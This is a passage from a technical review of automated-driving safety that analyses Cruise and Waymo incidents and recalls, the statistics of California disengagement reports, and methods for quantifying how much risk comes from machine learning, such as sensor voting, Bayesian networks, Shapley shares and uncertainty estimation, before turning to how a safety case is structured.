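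The pedestrian had first walked across the robotaxi's own lane, in clear view of its sensors. During the 2.6 seconds she spent there, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, so replacing it with her true path would not have changed the car's behaviour. The weakness was therefore in how the car used the prediction. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules, which require a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action for the pedestrian's safety.

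She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. At least 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it did not check whether two other road users might collide with each other. Hand-written software with the same omission would have ignored the danger too. Cruise staff defended the design by calling the scenario an "insane hypothetical", although at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

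The next failure was in perception. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software lost track of her and then classified her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, even with the brakes' delay, but the car sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact. With an accurate picture of the scene, it might well have reacted in time. The published facts do not show whether the software lost her because of a lack of training data, the tracking method or something else.

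After the impact, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. The software classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. A mapping error helped trigger this manoeuvre. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, so the sensor data was still enough to show that someone was there. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff, which would have prevented the dragging even with the same perception software.

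The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault. Koopman takes this as a sign of how much functional insufficiencies matter, because a search limited to such faults would have found nothing to repair.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's school-bus problem shows how a learned component and a rule can together cause a failure. In December 2025, the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had slowed or stopped for a school bus, then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

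The software had long included features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features caused no such incidents until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The cars had already reacted to the buses, so a failure to detect them does not explain these incidents.

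Either restoring the old prediction method or changing the rule should have been enough to stop this behaviour. Waymo changed the rule so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over remaining stopped for a school bus. An engineer who looked only at the repair would call the problem a specification insufficiency, while one who looked only at what had changed in August would blame prediction. Waymo does not state in the filing whether the new prediction method was learned. It probably was, given the company's reliance on a learned foundation model, but the filing contains nothing about training data. Waymo also left the form's "description of the cause" field blank.

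The August release may not explain every incident. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations "since May 2025", which is three months before the release. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it considered earlier incidents likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. A week later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, referred to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the defect. Because one figure is for incidents and the other is for citations, the difference between them does not show how many incidents had another cause.

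One incident after the remedy clearly involved a different mechanism. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus, whose stop arms were out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

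The car would presumably have stayed where it was if it had received the correct answer. The immediate error was therefore human, but Waymo's engineers had decided when a car should request help and how it should use the answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the reason for the request. Better training might have made it unnecessary if the perception software could not identify the lights with confidence. If the software had recognised them and the procedure still required confirmation, the procedure was at fault.

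In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether Waymo's software update was an adequate remedy and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total count is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's filing, and Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

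The update may have worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo fully replaced it, while almost a year passed between the update and NHTSA's query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the following year. Two-thirds would have happened after the update, but the rate would have fallen from ten a month to fewer than four. The later incidents do show that the update left some causes in place, including the remote assistant's mistake.

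### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo gave two possible explanations for the failures that led to its recall over freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between traffic cones in the San Francisco Bay Area and onto freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

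The "and/or" leaves the source of the failure open. If the software did not recognise the cones as a closure, more training images might help. If it recognised the closure but gave more weight to another hazard, better recognition would not fix the failure. Engineers could tell which happened by giving the planner a correct description of the closed lane and rerunning the scene. Waymo may have done this, but the filing does not include such a result.

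The remedy addressed both explanations at once. By 29 June, Waymo had improved the recognition of construction zones, given them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It had also improved its procedures for avoiding planned closures and increased help from remote staff. Combining these changes is sensible if the aim is to reduce risk quickly, but even complete success would not have shown which change was responsible.

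The success was incomplete, as Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

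A company can narrow the ODD by removing freeways without knowing the cause of the failure. Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that one of its unoccupied cars encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis, tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Such a restriction protects people only if the company can tell in time that a road is likely to flood.

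Summaries of Waymo's earlier recalls are even less informative about causes:

- In *Waymo Llc* (2024), the defect is that the software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. Too few towed vehicles in the training data could have this effect, but so could a hand-written assumption that vehicles move in the direction they face.
- *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) concerns cars that could fail to avoid a pole. It lists affected map releases as well as software releases, so an error in the map may have contributed.
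- *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025) concerns collisions with chains and gates, and offers no explanation beyond the software.

### What California's test reports can show

A few well-documented cases are not enough to establish how often each cause occurs, so researchers have studied disengagement reports from California. Companies that test automated vehicles there must report disengagements, which are events in which control passes from the software to the human driver. Most disengagements do not lead to a crash, and each company decides which ones it has to report.

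*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known result. It examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents between September 2014 and November 2016, and concluded that machine learning was the primary cause of 64% of the disengagements. The researchers compiled a dictionary of phrases from the reports, and a program used it to give each report the tag that shared the most keywords with it. Each tag belonged to one of two categories, "ML/Design" or "System", and reports that fitted no tag counted as unknown.

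| Tag | Meaning | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Sudden external change, such as a construction zone, an emergency vehicle or an accident | ML/Design |
| Recognition system | Failure to recognise the surroundings correctly | ML/Design |
| Planner | Failure to anticipate another driver's behaviour | ML/Design |
| Design bug | The car was not designed for an unforeseen situation | ML/Design |
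| AV controller | Wrong decisions or predictions | ML/Design |
| AV controller | No response to commands | System |
| Sensor | Failure to localise in time | System |
| Network | Data rate too high for the network | System |
| Computer system | A problem such as processor overload | System |
| Software | A problem such as a hang or crash | System |
| Hang/crash | An error from the watchdog timer, which detects stalled software | System |

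Much of the "ML/Design" category is open-context uncertainty. An unforeseen situation would also be difficult for a hand-written program to handle, and the sudden appearance of an emergency vehicle does not depend on how the software was made. Banerjee and colleagues also count undetected cyclists, rain and sun glare as machine-learning problems, because they involve interpreting sensor data. One Waymo report, "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user", was tagged "Environment" and so counted towards machine learning.

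One of their two case studies shows the same tendency. A Waymo prototype signalled a right turn, stopped at an intersection and then edged forward to get a better view of cross traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the accident to learning-based perception and control. But a car with hand-written software may also have to edge forward for a better view, and the driver behind could misread that just as easily. They acknowledge that manufacturers had not disclosed how their systems worked. They therefore built a general model of such a system from technical literature, and could not know which planners were learned.

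It would be useful to move the open-context cases out of the 64% and calculate the rest, but the published figures do not permit it. Banerjee and colleagues show the shares of individual tags only as coloured bars without numbers. They give percentages for the broader categories, but only for five manufacturers:

| Manufacturer | Reports | Planning and control (ML/Design) | Perception (ML/Design) | System | Unknown |
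|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 38% | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Waymo | 464 | 10% | 53% | 36% | 0% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 0% | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| Tesla | 182 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Nissan | 135 | 36% | 50% | 14% | 0% |

These percentages leave out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which supplied 3,711 of the 5,328 reports, or 70%. Banerjee and colleagues set Tesla's figures aside because the causes of nearly all its disengagements were unknown. Weighting the other four manufacturers by their number of reports gives 921 "ML/Design" cases out of 1,431, or 64%. The widely cited percentage therefore seems to be based on about a quarter of the disengagements in the study.

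Even among these four manufacturers, the share ranges from 3% at Volkswagen to 88% at Delphi. Reporting habits probably explain part of the difference. All of Volkswagen's disengagements were automatic, meaning the system itself gave up control. Software can detect a stalled process much more easily than it can detect that it has mistaken a pedestrian for a pole, so automatic disengagements are likely to over-represent computer faults.

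### Newer counts

Khan and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Transportation, sorted California's reports for 2022 and 2023 by the part of the driving task that went wrong. They stress that their categories mostly describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes, because the reports are too brief. The table gives each category's share of the reports with a known cause.

| Category | 2022 | 2023 |
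|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 11% | 6% |
| Perception | 21% | 13% |
| Prediction | 19% | 31% |
| Planning | 29% | 8% |
| Control | 7% | 17% |
| System hardware and software | 12% | 24% |
| Factors outside the ADS | 2% | 1% |

Planning fell from first place to fifth within a year, which reflects who filed reports more than it reflects the technology. Apple submitted 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. In 2023, 60% of Apple's 3,194 reports concerned prediction, and these made up almost all of that category. aiMotive supplied about 70% of the perception reports. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements over the two years, sometimes only as a precaution, so the categories partly reflect what worried test drivers.

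Studies also differ in how they classify causes outside the vehicle. Khan and colleagues count construction zones and badly behaved road users as factors outside the ADS, whereas Banerjee and colleagues count them under machine learning. In an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, summarised by Khan and colleagues, a separate category for environmental conditions and other road users contains 12% of the cases, compared with 1% or 2% in the newer data. Traffic is unlikely to have become that much easier. Reports may instead be omitting external causes, as when a test driver writes "incorrect prediction" after another car cuts in, which records the software's error but not the other driver's.

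Another study in Khan and colleagues' review comes closer to the causal model of ISO 21448. Its researchers examined more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and attributed 69% to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. In 9% the cause was unclear, and in 8% the system correctly handed over control without any hazard. This supports the view that most problems arise in systems with no broken part. But functional insufficiencies include missing requirements and sensor limits as well as neural network errors, so the 69% does not measure AI-specific uncertainty either.

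Because sorting thousands of reports by hand is slow, Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. For each 2023 report, they gave Google's Gemini Pro similar examples from 2022 and compared the category it assigned with their own. The categories matched for 95% of the reports, compared with 53% for the better of two older machine-learning methods. But many reports repeat the same wording, and counting each distinct description only once reduced the agreement to between 74% and 78%, depending on the number of examples. The model also had only the company's description to work from. If that description gives "prediction" as the cause, neither the model nor a human reader can determine whether a neural network misjudged an ordinary manoeuvre or another driver did something nobody could have predicted.

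## Can the share of risk due to learning be put into numbers?

California's disengagement reports depend on what test drivers and companies choose to write, so counting them cannot give a reliable figure for the share of risk due to machine learning. Engineers can instead measure how often a car's components fail and calculate how many collisions would result. Dividing these collisions between learning and the open context is harder, because most require both a difficult scene and a component that handles it badly.

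### How far a car must drive without a collision

Suppose a developer has to show that its car will have at most one collision per 3.85 million km on average. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, a car exactly at this limit has a probability of *e*<sup>−*d*/3.85</sup> of driving *d* million km without one. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%, so

*d* = 3.85 × ln 20 ≈ 11.5 million km.

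*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same formula appears in ISO 21448. The standard does not prescribe a confidence level, but the choice greatly affects the distance, which grows to 17.7 million km at 99% confidence.

A single collision ends the test. The developer cannot make up for it by driving further, because that would give an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck. A developer who wants to allow for one collision has to decide this beforehand and plan for about 18.3 million km. Even a car with half the permitted collision rate would have only a 22% chance of completing the 11.5 million km without a collision, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance.

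A car that passes the test has had no collisions, so engineers have no causes to trace. If it fails, they have one collision, which is too few for a percentage. Bigger fleets produce more crashes, but engineers still can't determine the causes from crash rates alone. Waymo reports 0.28 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 1.63 for its human benchmark. Its rate is higher in Austin (0.37) than in Los Angeles (0.21), but so is the human benchmark (2.37 against 1.23), so local conditions probably explain most of the difference. Waymo presumably uses much the same learned software in both cities, so comparing them gives almost no information about the risk due to learning.

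Comparing companies that rely on learning to different degrees might reveal more, but it would require knowing how many miles their vehicles have driven. According to IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, other operators of highly automated vehicles publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to.

### Measuring the parts separately

Developers can estimate the risk of hitting an obstacle by separately estimating how often obstacles appear and how often the car fails to react to them, then multiplying the two figures. Betschinske and colleagues explain that if each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence.

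Suppose an obstacle appears once every 1,000 km and the car fails to detect one in 10,000. It would then have a collision every 10 million km. Confirming such a low miss rate takes tens of thousands of encounters, and the car would have to drive tens of millions of kilometres in traffic to meet that many obstacles. The method saves effort only if developers can stage the encounters on a test track or replay suitable recordings.

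BMW used many such measurements to validate its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling and three colleagues describe the method in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, using numbers simplified for illustration. In one example, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian, so a single false detection does not stop the car.

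In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A sensor with no misses so far could still miss the next pedestrian, so the framework does not set its miss probability to zero. It estimates the probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* misses in *n* encounters, which is the average over all possible values if every value seemed equally plausible before the test. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

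*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

The first three terms each count the case of three simultaneous misses, and the last term corrects for this. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as many encounters.

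Each of the three probabilities covers a sensor together with the software that interprets its data, so a miss counts the same whether spray hid the pedestrian or the neural network misclassified a clear image. Werling and colleagues deliberately chose not to separate such causes. They see no need to do so when assessing the hazard, because a programming error, a flipped hardware bit, a network's misclassification and an error in a conventional tracking filter can all make a car brake for no reason. They found that their statistical methods largely apply to any technology, although learned components need extra precautions, such as test data hidden from the development team. BMW could therefore estimate its system's risk without calculating how much of it was due to learning.

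To estimate that share, engineers could check whether the pedestrian was visible in the sensor data for each miss. But the example contains only three misses. If the pedestrian was visible in two of them, "67% due to the software" would be a very weak estimate, and it would still combine errors from the learned and hand-written parts of the software.

### When sensors fail together

The figure of 1.1 in 100,000 depends on the sensors failing independently, which they often don't. Radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car starts braking later and needs more room to stop. Engineers call such a shared influence a common cause.

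Suppose a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 encounters and makes the vote fail half the time. It would add 5 failures per 100,000 encounters to the 1.1 caused by independent misses, or 82% of the total. If developers then halved every sensor's independent miss rate, failures from independent misses would fall by three quarters, but total failures would fall by only 13%.

The original test would probably not reveal the condition. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of not including it. The condition also adds at most one miss per 10,000 encounters to any single sensor's record. Statisticians have models for dependent failures, but engineers have to estimate the strength of the dependence from the failures, which are rare.

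The arithmetic is also the same whatever the source of the shared condition. It could be wet snow that covers all three sensors, which would be open-context uncertainty, or a labelling guide that omits electric scooters, which could cause an AI-specific failure if developers used it for all three networks. In BMW's example, the networks are trained on separate data sets as a precaution against shared learning errors. This helps against accidental gaps in one data set, but not if everyone who collected the data had the same incomplete idea of what a road user looks like.

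Failures can also depend on one another over time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) models a car that has to detect an obstacle within a stretch of road that begins at a certain distance from the obstacle and ends where the car can no longer stop in time. A faster sensor gives the software more chances within that stretch. Suppose the stretch is 15 metres long, the car travels at 15 m/s and the sensor delivers ten images a second, so the software has ten chances. If it misses the obstacle in 20% of images, independently each time, it misses all ten about once in ten million encounters. But if one obstacle in five is unfamiliar and the software misses it in every image, it fails in one encounter out of five, even though the share of images with a miss is still 20%.

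Betschinske and colleagues accept redundancy as a way to reduce testing, provided that engineers rule out shared failures or include them in the model. Doing either requires detailed knowledge of how the system works inside. They reviewed ten approaches to reducing road tests and found none that could fully replace driving in real traffic.

### From a blocked lane to an injury rate

BMW's framework handles known common causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram of random quantities with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly influences. Engineers estimate each quantity's probabilities given only the quantities that point to it, so they can use different data for different parts of the diagram, such as fleet recordings for traffic, track tests for sensors and accident statistics for injuries.

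Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that has stopped partly in the automated car's lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car has to detect it and brake. In the example, recordings from customers' cars suggest that such an encounter occurs once every 50 hours. If failing to brake always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal, a limit of one death per billion hours allows the system to fail in only one of every 2 million encounters.

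Testing the complete system to that level would take about 2 million flawless trials. With a two-out-of-three vote and independent failures, about 2,450 flawless trials per sensor would be enough, since 3/(2,452)² is roughly one in 2 million. The sensors in the example again miss 0, 1 and 2 obstacles in 1,000 trials, which gives an estimate of 1.1 in 100,000, about 22 times the limit. This is only a first estimate, because a late detection can still reduce the speed of the impact.

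The full model therefore includes the distance at which each sensor detects the obstruction, the car's speed, and the obstructing vehicle's position and angle. The engineers vary several factors at once to find out which ones matter. In a demonstration with artificial data, 96 trials covering every combination of four factors showed that the effect of angle on detection depended on speed. This interaction did not show up in another 100 trials that changed only one factor at a time. Similarly, a team that tested rain and speed separately could miss a danger that occurs only when the car drives fast in the rain.

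A computer then simulates 100,000 encounters with the obstruction, drawing every quantity at random according to the diagram. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that comes to 1.12 such injuries per million hours, more than seven times the 0.15 that the example assumes for human drivers in all situations.

The next step, sensitivity analysis, is meant "to assign the risk to its sources". In the example, the car's speed has the largest effect on the risk. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the obstruction later and the car needs more distance to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly help. BMW's engineers noticed that such obstructions tend to occur when the neighbouring lane is congested, so their solution limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in that lane. This solution changes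 neither the neural networks nor the traffic, and an analysis limited to the networks' share of the risk might have missed it.

Some forms of sensitivity analysis calculate what percentage of the variation in the outcome comes from each input, but these percentages are not shares of risk. Suppose a requirement omits a type of obstacle, and this adds the same injury probability to every simulated encounter. The omission raises the risk but causes no variation between encounters, so its share of the variation is zero.

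*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model, which divides failures between perception and the "driving policy" that chooses the car's response. An accident can occur only while there is a hazard on the road, and some hazards disappear before the car has reacted to them. In one setting for fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it late or crashes. The paper finds that the components' contributions to safety vary considerably, and that safety differs between conditions within one ODD. The same perception software can thus account for more accidents on one road than on another. Both perception and the driving policy may be learned, so dividing failures between them does not necessarily isolate the share of risk due to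 learning.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

The difficulty remains even if engineers know every probability exactly. Suppose 1% of a learned detector's encounters with pedestrians happen in rare scenes. It misses 10% of the pedestrians in those scenes and 0.1% in all others. In 100,000 encounters, it would miss 100 pedestrians in rare scenes and 99 in ordinary ones, or 199 altogether.

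A perfect detector would prevent all 199 misses, which suggests that learning is responsible for 100% of the risk. Keeping the car away from rare scenes would prevent 100 misses, which suggests that the open context is responsible for about 50%. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to about 150% because either change alone would prevent the misses in rare scenes.

Game theory offers a way to divide such a joint effect, called the Shapley value after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. One imagines making the repairs one after another, credits each with the additional misses it prevents, and averages over all possible orders. With two repairs, there are only two orders:

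| Order | Credited to the perfect detector | Credited to avoiding rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector first | 199 | 0 |
| Rare scenes first | 99 | 100 |
| Average | 149 (75%) | 50 (25%) |

These shares add up to 100% only because the method divides the overlap equally. Nothing about pedestrians or neural networks requires an equal division. A regulator who thinks a manufacturer must handle every scene in its ODD could reasonably assign the whole overlap to the detector.

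The result also depends on which repairs are on the list. Suppose engineers add a third repair to the list, an independent backup system that would catch every miss. The three repairs can be made in six orders, and the detector's share falls from 75% to 42%. The backup also gets 42%, and avoiding rare scenes gets 17% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). The shares change even though the car on the road is the same, since the engineers have only thought of another way to improve it.

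The share also depends on the choice to compare the learned detector with a perfect one. AI-specific uncertainty exists because a component was learned, so a natural comparison might be with a detector that engineers wrote by hand. Suppose the hand-written detector misses 12% of pedestrians in rare scenes and 2% elsewhere, which comes to 2,100 in 100,000 encounters. Compared with that, learning removes about nine-tenths of the risk, so its "share" is negative. The car is safer with the learned detector, even though that detector brings uncertainties the hand-written one would not have, such as the effect of its training data.

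In practice, engineers would also have to estimate the miss rates. A test with 1,000 encounters would include about ten rare scenes. In those ten, a detector with a true miss rate of 10% could easily miss zero, one or two pedestrians. BMW's formula would give estimated miss rates of 8%, 17% or 25%, respectively. If the other figures were known, the estimated share of misses that occur in rare scenes would be 46%, 63% or 72%, depending on chance alone. Collecting more ordinary scenes would not help much. Engineers could use Good–Turing to estimate how often the car will meet new types of scene, but not how often the detector will fail in them.

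None of these calculations includes severity. If rare scenes occur mostly on fast roads, each miss there may cause more harm than several in a car park, and the shares would change again.

### How far to trust a test score

A miss rate is only as good as the test behind it. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose a way to reduce a test score according to the doubts about it. They use Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculation that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. After *r* successes and *s* failures, it assigns three numbers that add up to 1:

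- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

If a detector finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians, belief is 0.978, disbelief is 0.020 and uncertainty is 0.002. The expected success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, or 97.9%. BMW's formula would give the same estimate.

Now suppose engineers have only 95% trust in the labels of the test images. The method multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.95 and moves the rest into uncertainty. The expected success rate falls to 95.5%. A second doubt of equal size, such as whether the test images resemble real traffic, lowers it to 93.2%. The estimated miss rate has risen from 2.1% to 6.8%, although the detector is the same.

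Herd and Burton apply the method to a network that recognises traffic signs, and conclude that single test scores tend to overstate performance. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a summary of their work, describes a measured recall of 98% (recall is the share of relevant objects that the network finds). Allowing for measurement uncertainty gives a cautious estimate of 96%, and including what the engineers know about the network's calibration lowers it to about 95%.

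The three lost percentage points measure assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about the argument, not how many signs the network will misread. Attributing two of them to the test and one to learning therefore doesn't show how much of the risk comes from learning. A hand-coded sign reader with the same test results would lose the same two points for the measurement, and further testing could recover some of them without any change to the car.

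The size of the correction also depends on a judgement about how far to trust the labels. In the example, raising that trust from 95% to 99% would change the result from 95.5% to 97.4%.

Where trust is missing, the method also assumes the detector has an even chance of being right, which always lowers a high score. Correcting bad labels can instead raise a score, as it did for one detector when Penquitt and colleagues relabelled KITTI.

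Two papers connect such scores to safety requirements. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use Subjective Logic to judge whether measurements of a learned function show that it meets a requirement, and with what confidence. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) applies the same logic to the safety contract between a component and its surroundings.

### Estimating uncertainty while driving

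A test score is an average, but a car needs an estimate of how reliable its perception is at a particular moment. One approach, called an uncertainty wrapper, leaves the neural network unchanged and adds a second model that uses the current conditions to estimate the probability of an error.

Kläs gives a reason for using two models. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a network decide which traffic sign it shows, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is very useful for predicting whether the answer will be wrong. Kläs also warns against estimating uncertainty from the data used to develop the network, which may make the estimates overconfident.

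A simple wrapper could sort test images by weather. Suppose a sign reader makes 9 errors in 2,000 clear images and 11 in 200 rainy ones. With BMW's formula, the wrapper would report an error probability of 0.5% in clear weather and 6% in rain, and the car could slow down when the figure rises. A separate check could estimate the chance that the car has left the area for which its developers tested the sign reader. If that chance is 1% and the wrapper counts every reading outside the area as wrong, the clear-weather figure rises to 1.5%.

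These parts follow Kläs and Vollmer's classes of uncertainty, but they do not necessarily correspond to shares for learning and the open context. The extra errors in rain may come from a limit of the camera or from a gap in the training data, as with the detectors that did badly at night.

A wrapper also averages over everything it does not measure. Suppose 5% of the signs in rain are temporary ones, and the network misreads half of them. The wrapper would still report 6% for every sign in rain, which is far too low for the temporary signs and too high for the rest. Engineers cannot detect this from a single reading, because the network can read a sign correctly whether its error probability is 6% or 50%. They have to compare many estimates with the actual errors, and suitable images of rare conditions are hard to collect.

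### Separating randomness from ignorance

Other estimators are meant to divide a network's uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more training data would remove, and an aleatory part, which would remain. A common method trains several networks and compares their answers. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (both answers equally likely). The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average answer. The average of their individual entropies counts as aleatory, and the remainder, which comes from their disagreement, counts as epistemic.

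| Probability of "pedestrian" from two networks | Total | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The labels are correct only if the networks disagree on every input that their training data covers poorly, and training does not guarantee this. Two networks trained on few night images may both output 50% for a dark figure. The method would label this uncertainty aleatory even if more night images would remove it. Two networks trained on no images of electric scooters may both assign a 99% probability to a scooter rider being a pedestrian, and the method would then report almost no uncertainty of either kind.

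Engineers can check an estimator of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty by changing one thing at a time. Blurring the test images should mainly raise the aleatory part. Removing night scenes from the training data should mainly raise the epistemic part for night images. If both parts rise in both experiments, the estimator may still be a useful warning signal, but engineers cannot use its two numbers to tell the causes apart.

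Even a perfect estimator would not give the share of risk due to learning, because both kinds of uncertainty occur with and without learned components. Werling and colleagues think the two kinds are sometimes difficult to distinguish, and that the distinction is not crucial for estimating risk because both enter the same calculation. They use the distinction to decide whether to improve the system or collect more data.

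In the voting example, if the measured miss rates of 0, 1 and 2 in 1,000 were exactly right, the vote would fail in 2 of every million encounters. The estimate is 11 per million because the test was small. If the engineers tested ten times as many encounters and found the same miss rates, the estimate would fall to 2.6 per million without any change to the sensors or the networks.

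## How does the separation change the safety case and the rules that apply?

In a safety case, developers have to show which evidence addresses which danger. They also have to know which evidence to renew after the car or its surroundings change. They can use the separation for both without calculating what percentage of the risk comes from machine learning.

### Required behaviour comes first

When a robotaxi comes up to a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, it must stop and wait until the lights go off, because children may cross the road in front of the bus. Engineers can define this requirement before anyone decides how the car will recognise a bus. Nolte and colleagues recommend this order. They start from what the law, the operator and the public expect of the car, and leave open whether a failure would come from a broken part, a sensor limit, a learned component or a gap in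 the specification.

Some requirements at this level are specific enough to test directly, such as staying stopped while the lights flash. Others are more general. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a legal requirement that an ADS must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". No single test can confirm that an ADS meets this requirement. Developers have to work out which scenarios are foreseeable, such as a child running out from behind a bus, and this doesn't depend on the car's software. They also have to show that their tests cover the ODD and check that the car copes wherever a human driver would.

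Below this shared analysis, the safety case can branch according to what might make the car keep driving. The following layout combines Nolte and colleagues' order of work with what each standard covers.

| Branch | Possible cause at the school bus | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | The camera loses power | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies outside the learned parts | Low sun hides the lights, or a rule tells the car to clear the way for the bus | ISO 21448 |
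| Learned components | The detector misses the lights on a kind of bus that is rare in its training data | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Use and operation | A remote assistant gives a wrong answer, or the school district buys buses with a new type of light | ISO 21448 and UL 4600 |

Some causes belong to two branches, such as a detector that fails only in low sun. Developers can record such a cause in one branch and refer to it from the other, as long as the hazard itself appears only once. If separate teams analysed the hazard, one might accept one undetected bus in every 1,000 encounters while another designed the planner assuming one in 100,000.

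Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that developers should write the safety argument alongside the car from the earliest stage. In their experience, many in the car industry treat it as a final step before release, and an argument written that late tends to be built around whatever evidence already exists. For a learned component, that evidence would mostly be test scores. Drafting the argument early would force developers to ask which buses the scores should cover.

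### The branch for learned components

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* contains a detailed version of the branch for learned components. The branch's top claim is their safety contract, which requires the component's output to satisfy its guarantee often enough whenever the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the car hold. Burton and Herd leave hardware and software faults to a separate argument. They support the contract with five claims, G2 to G6, and the table applies these to a detector for a school bus's flashing lights.

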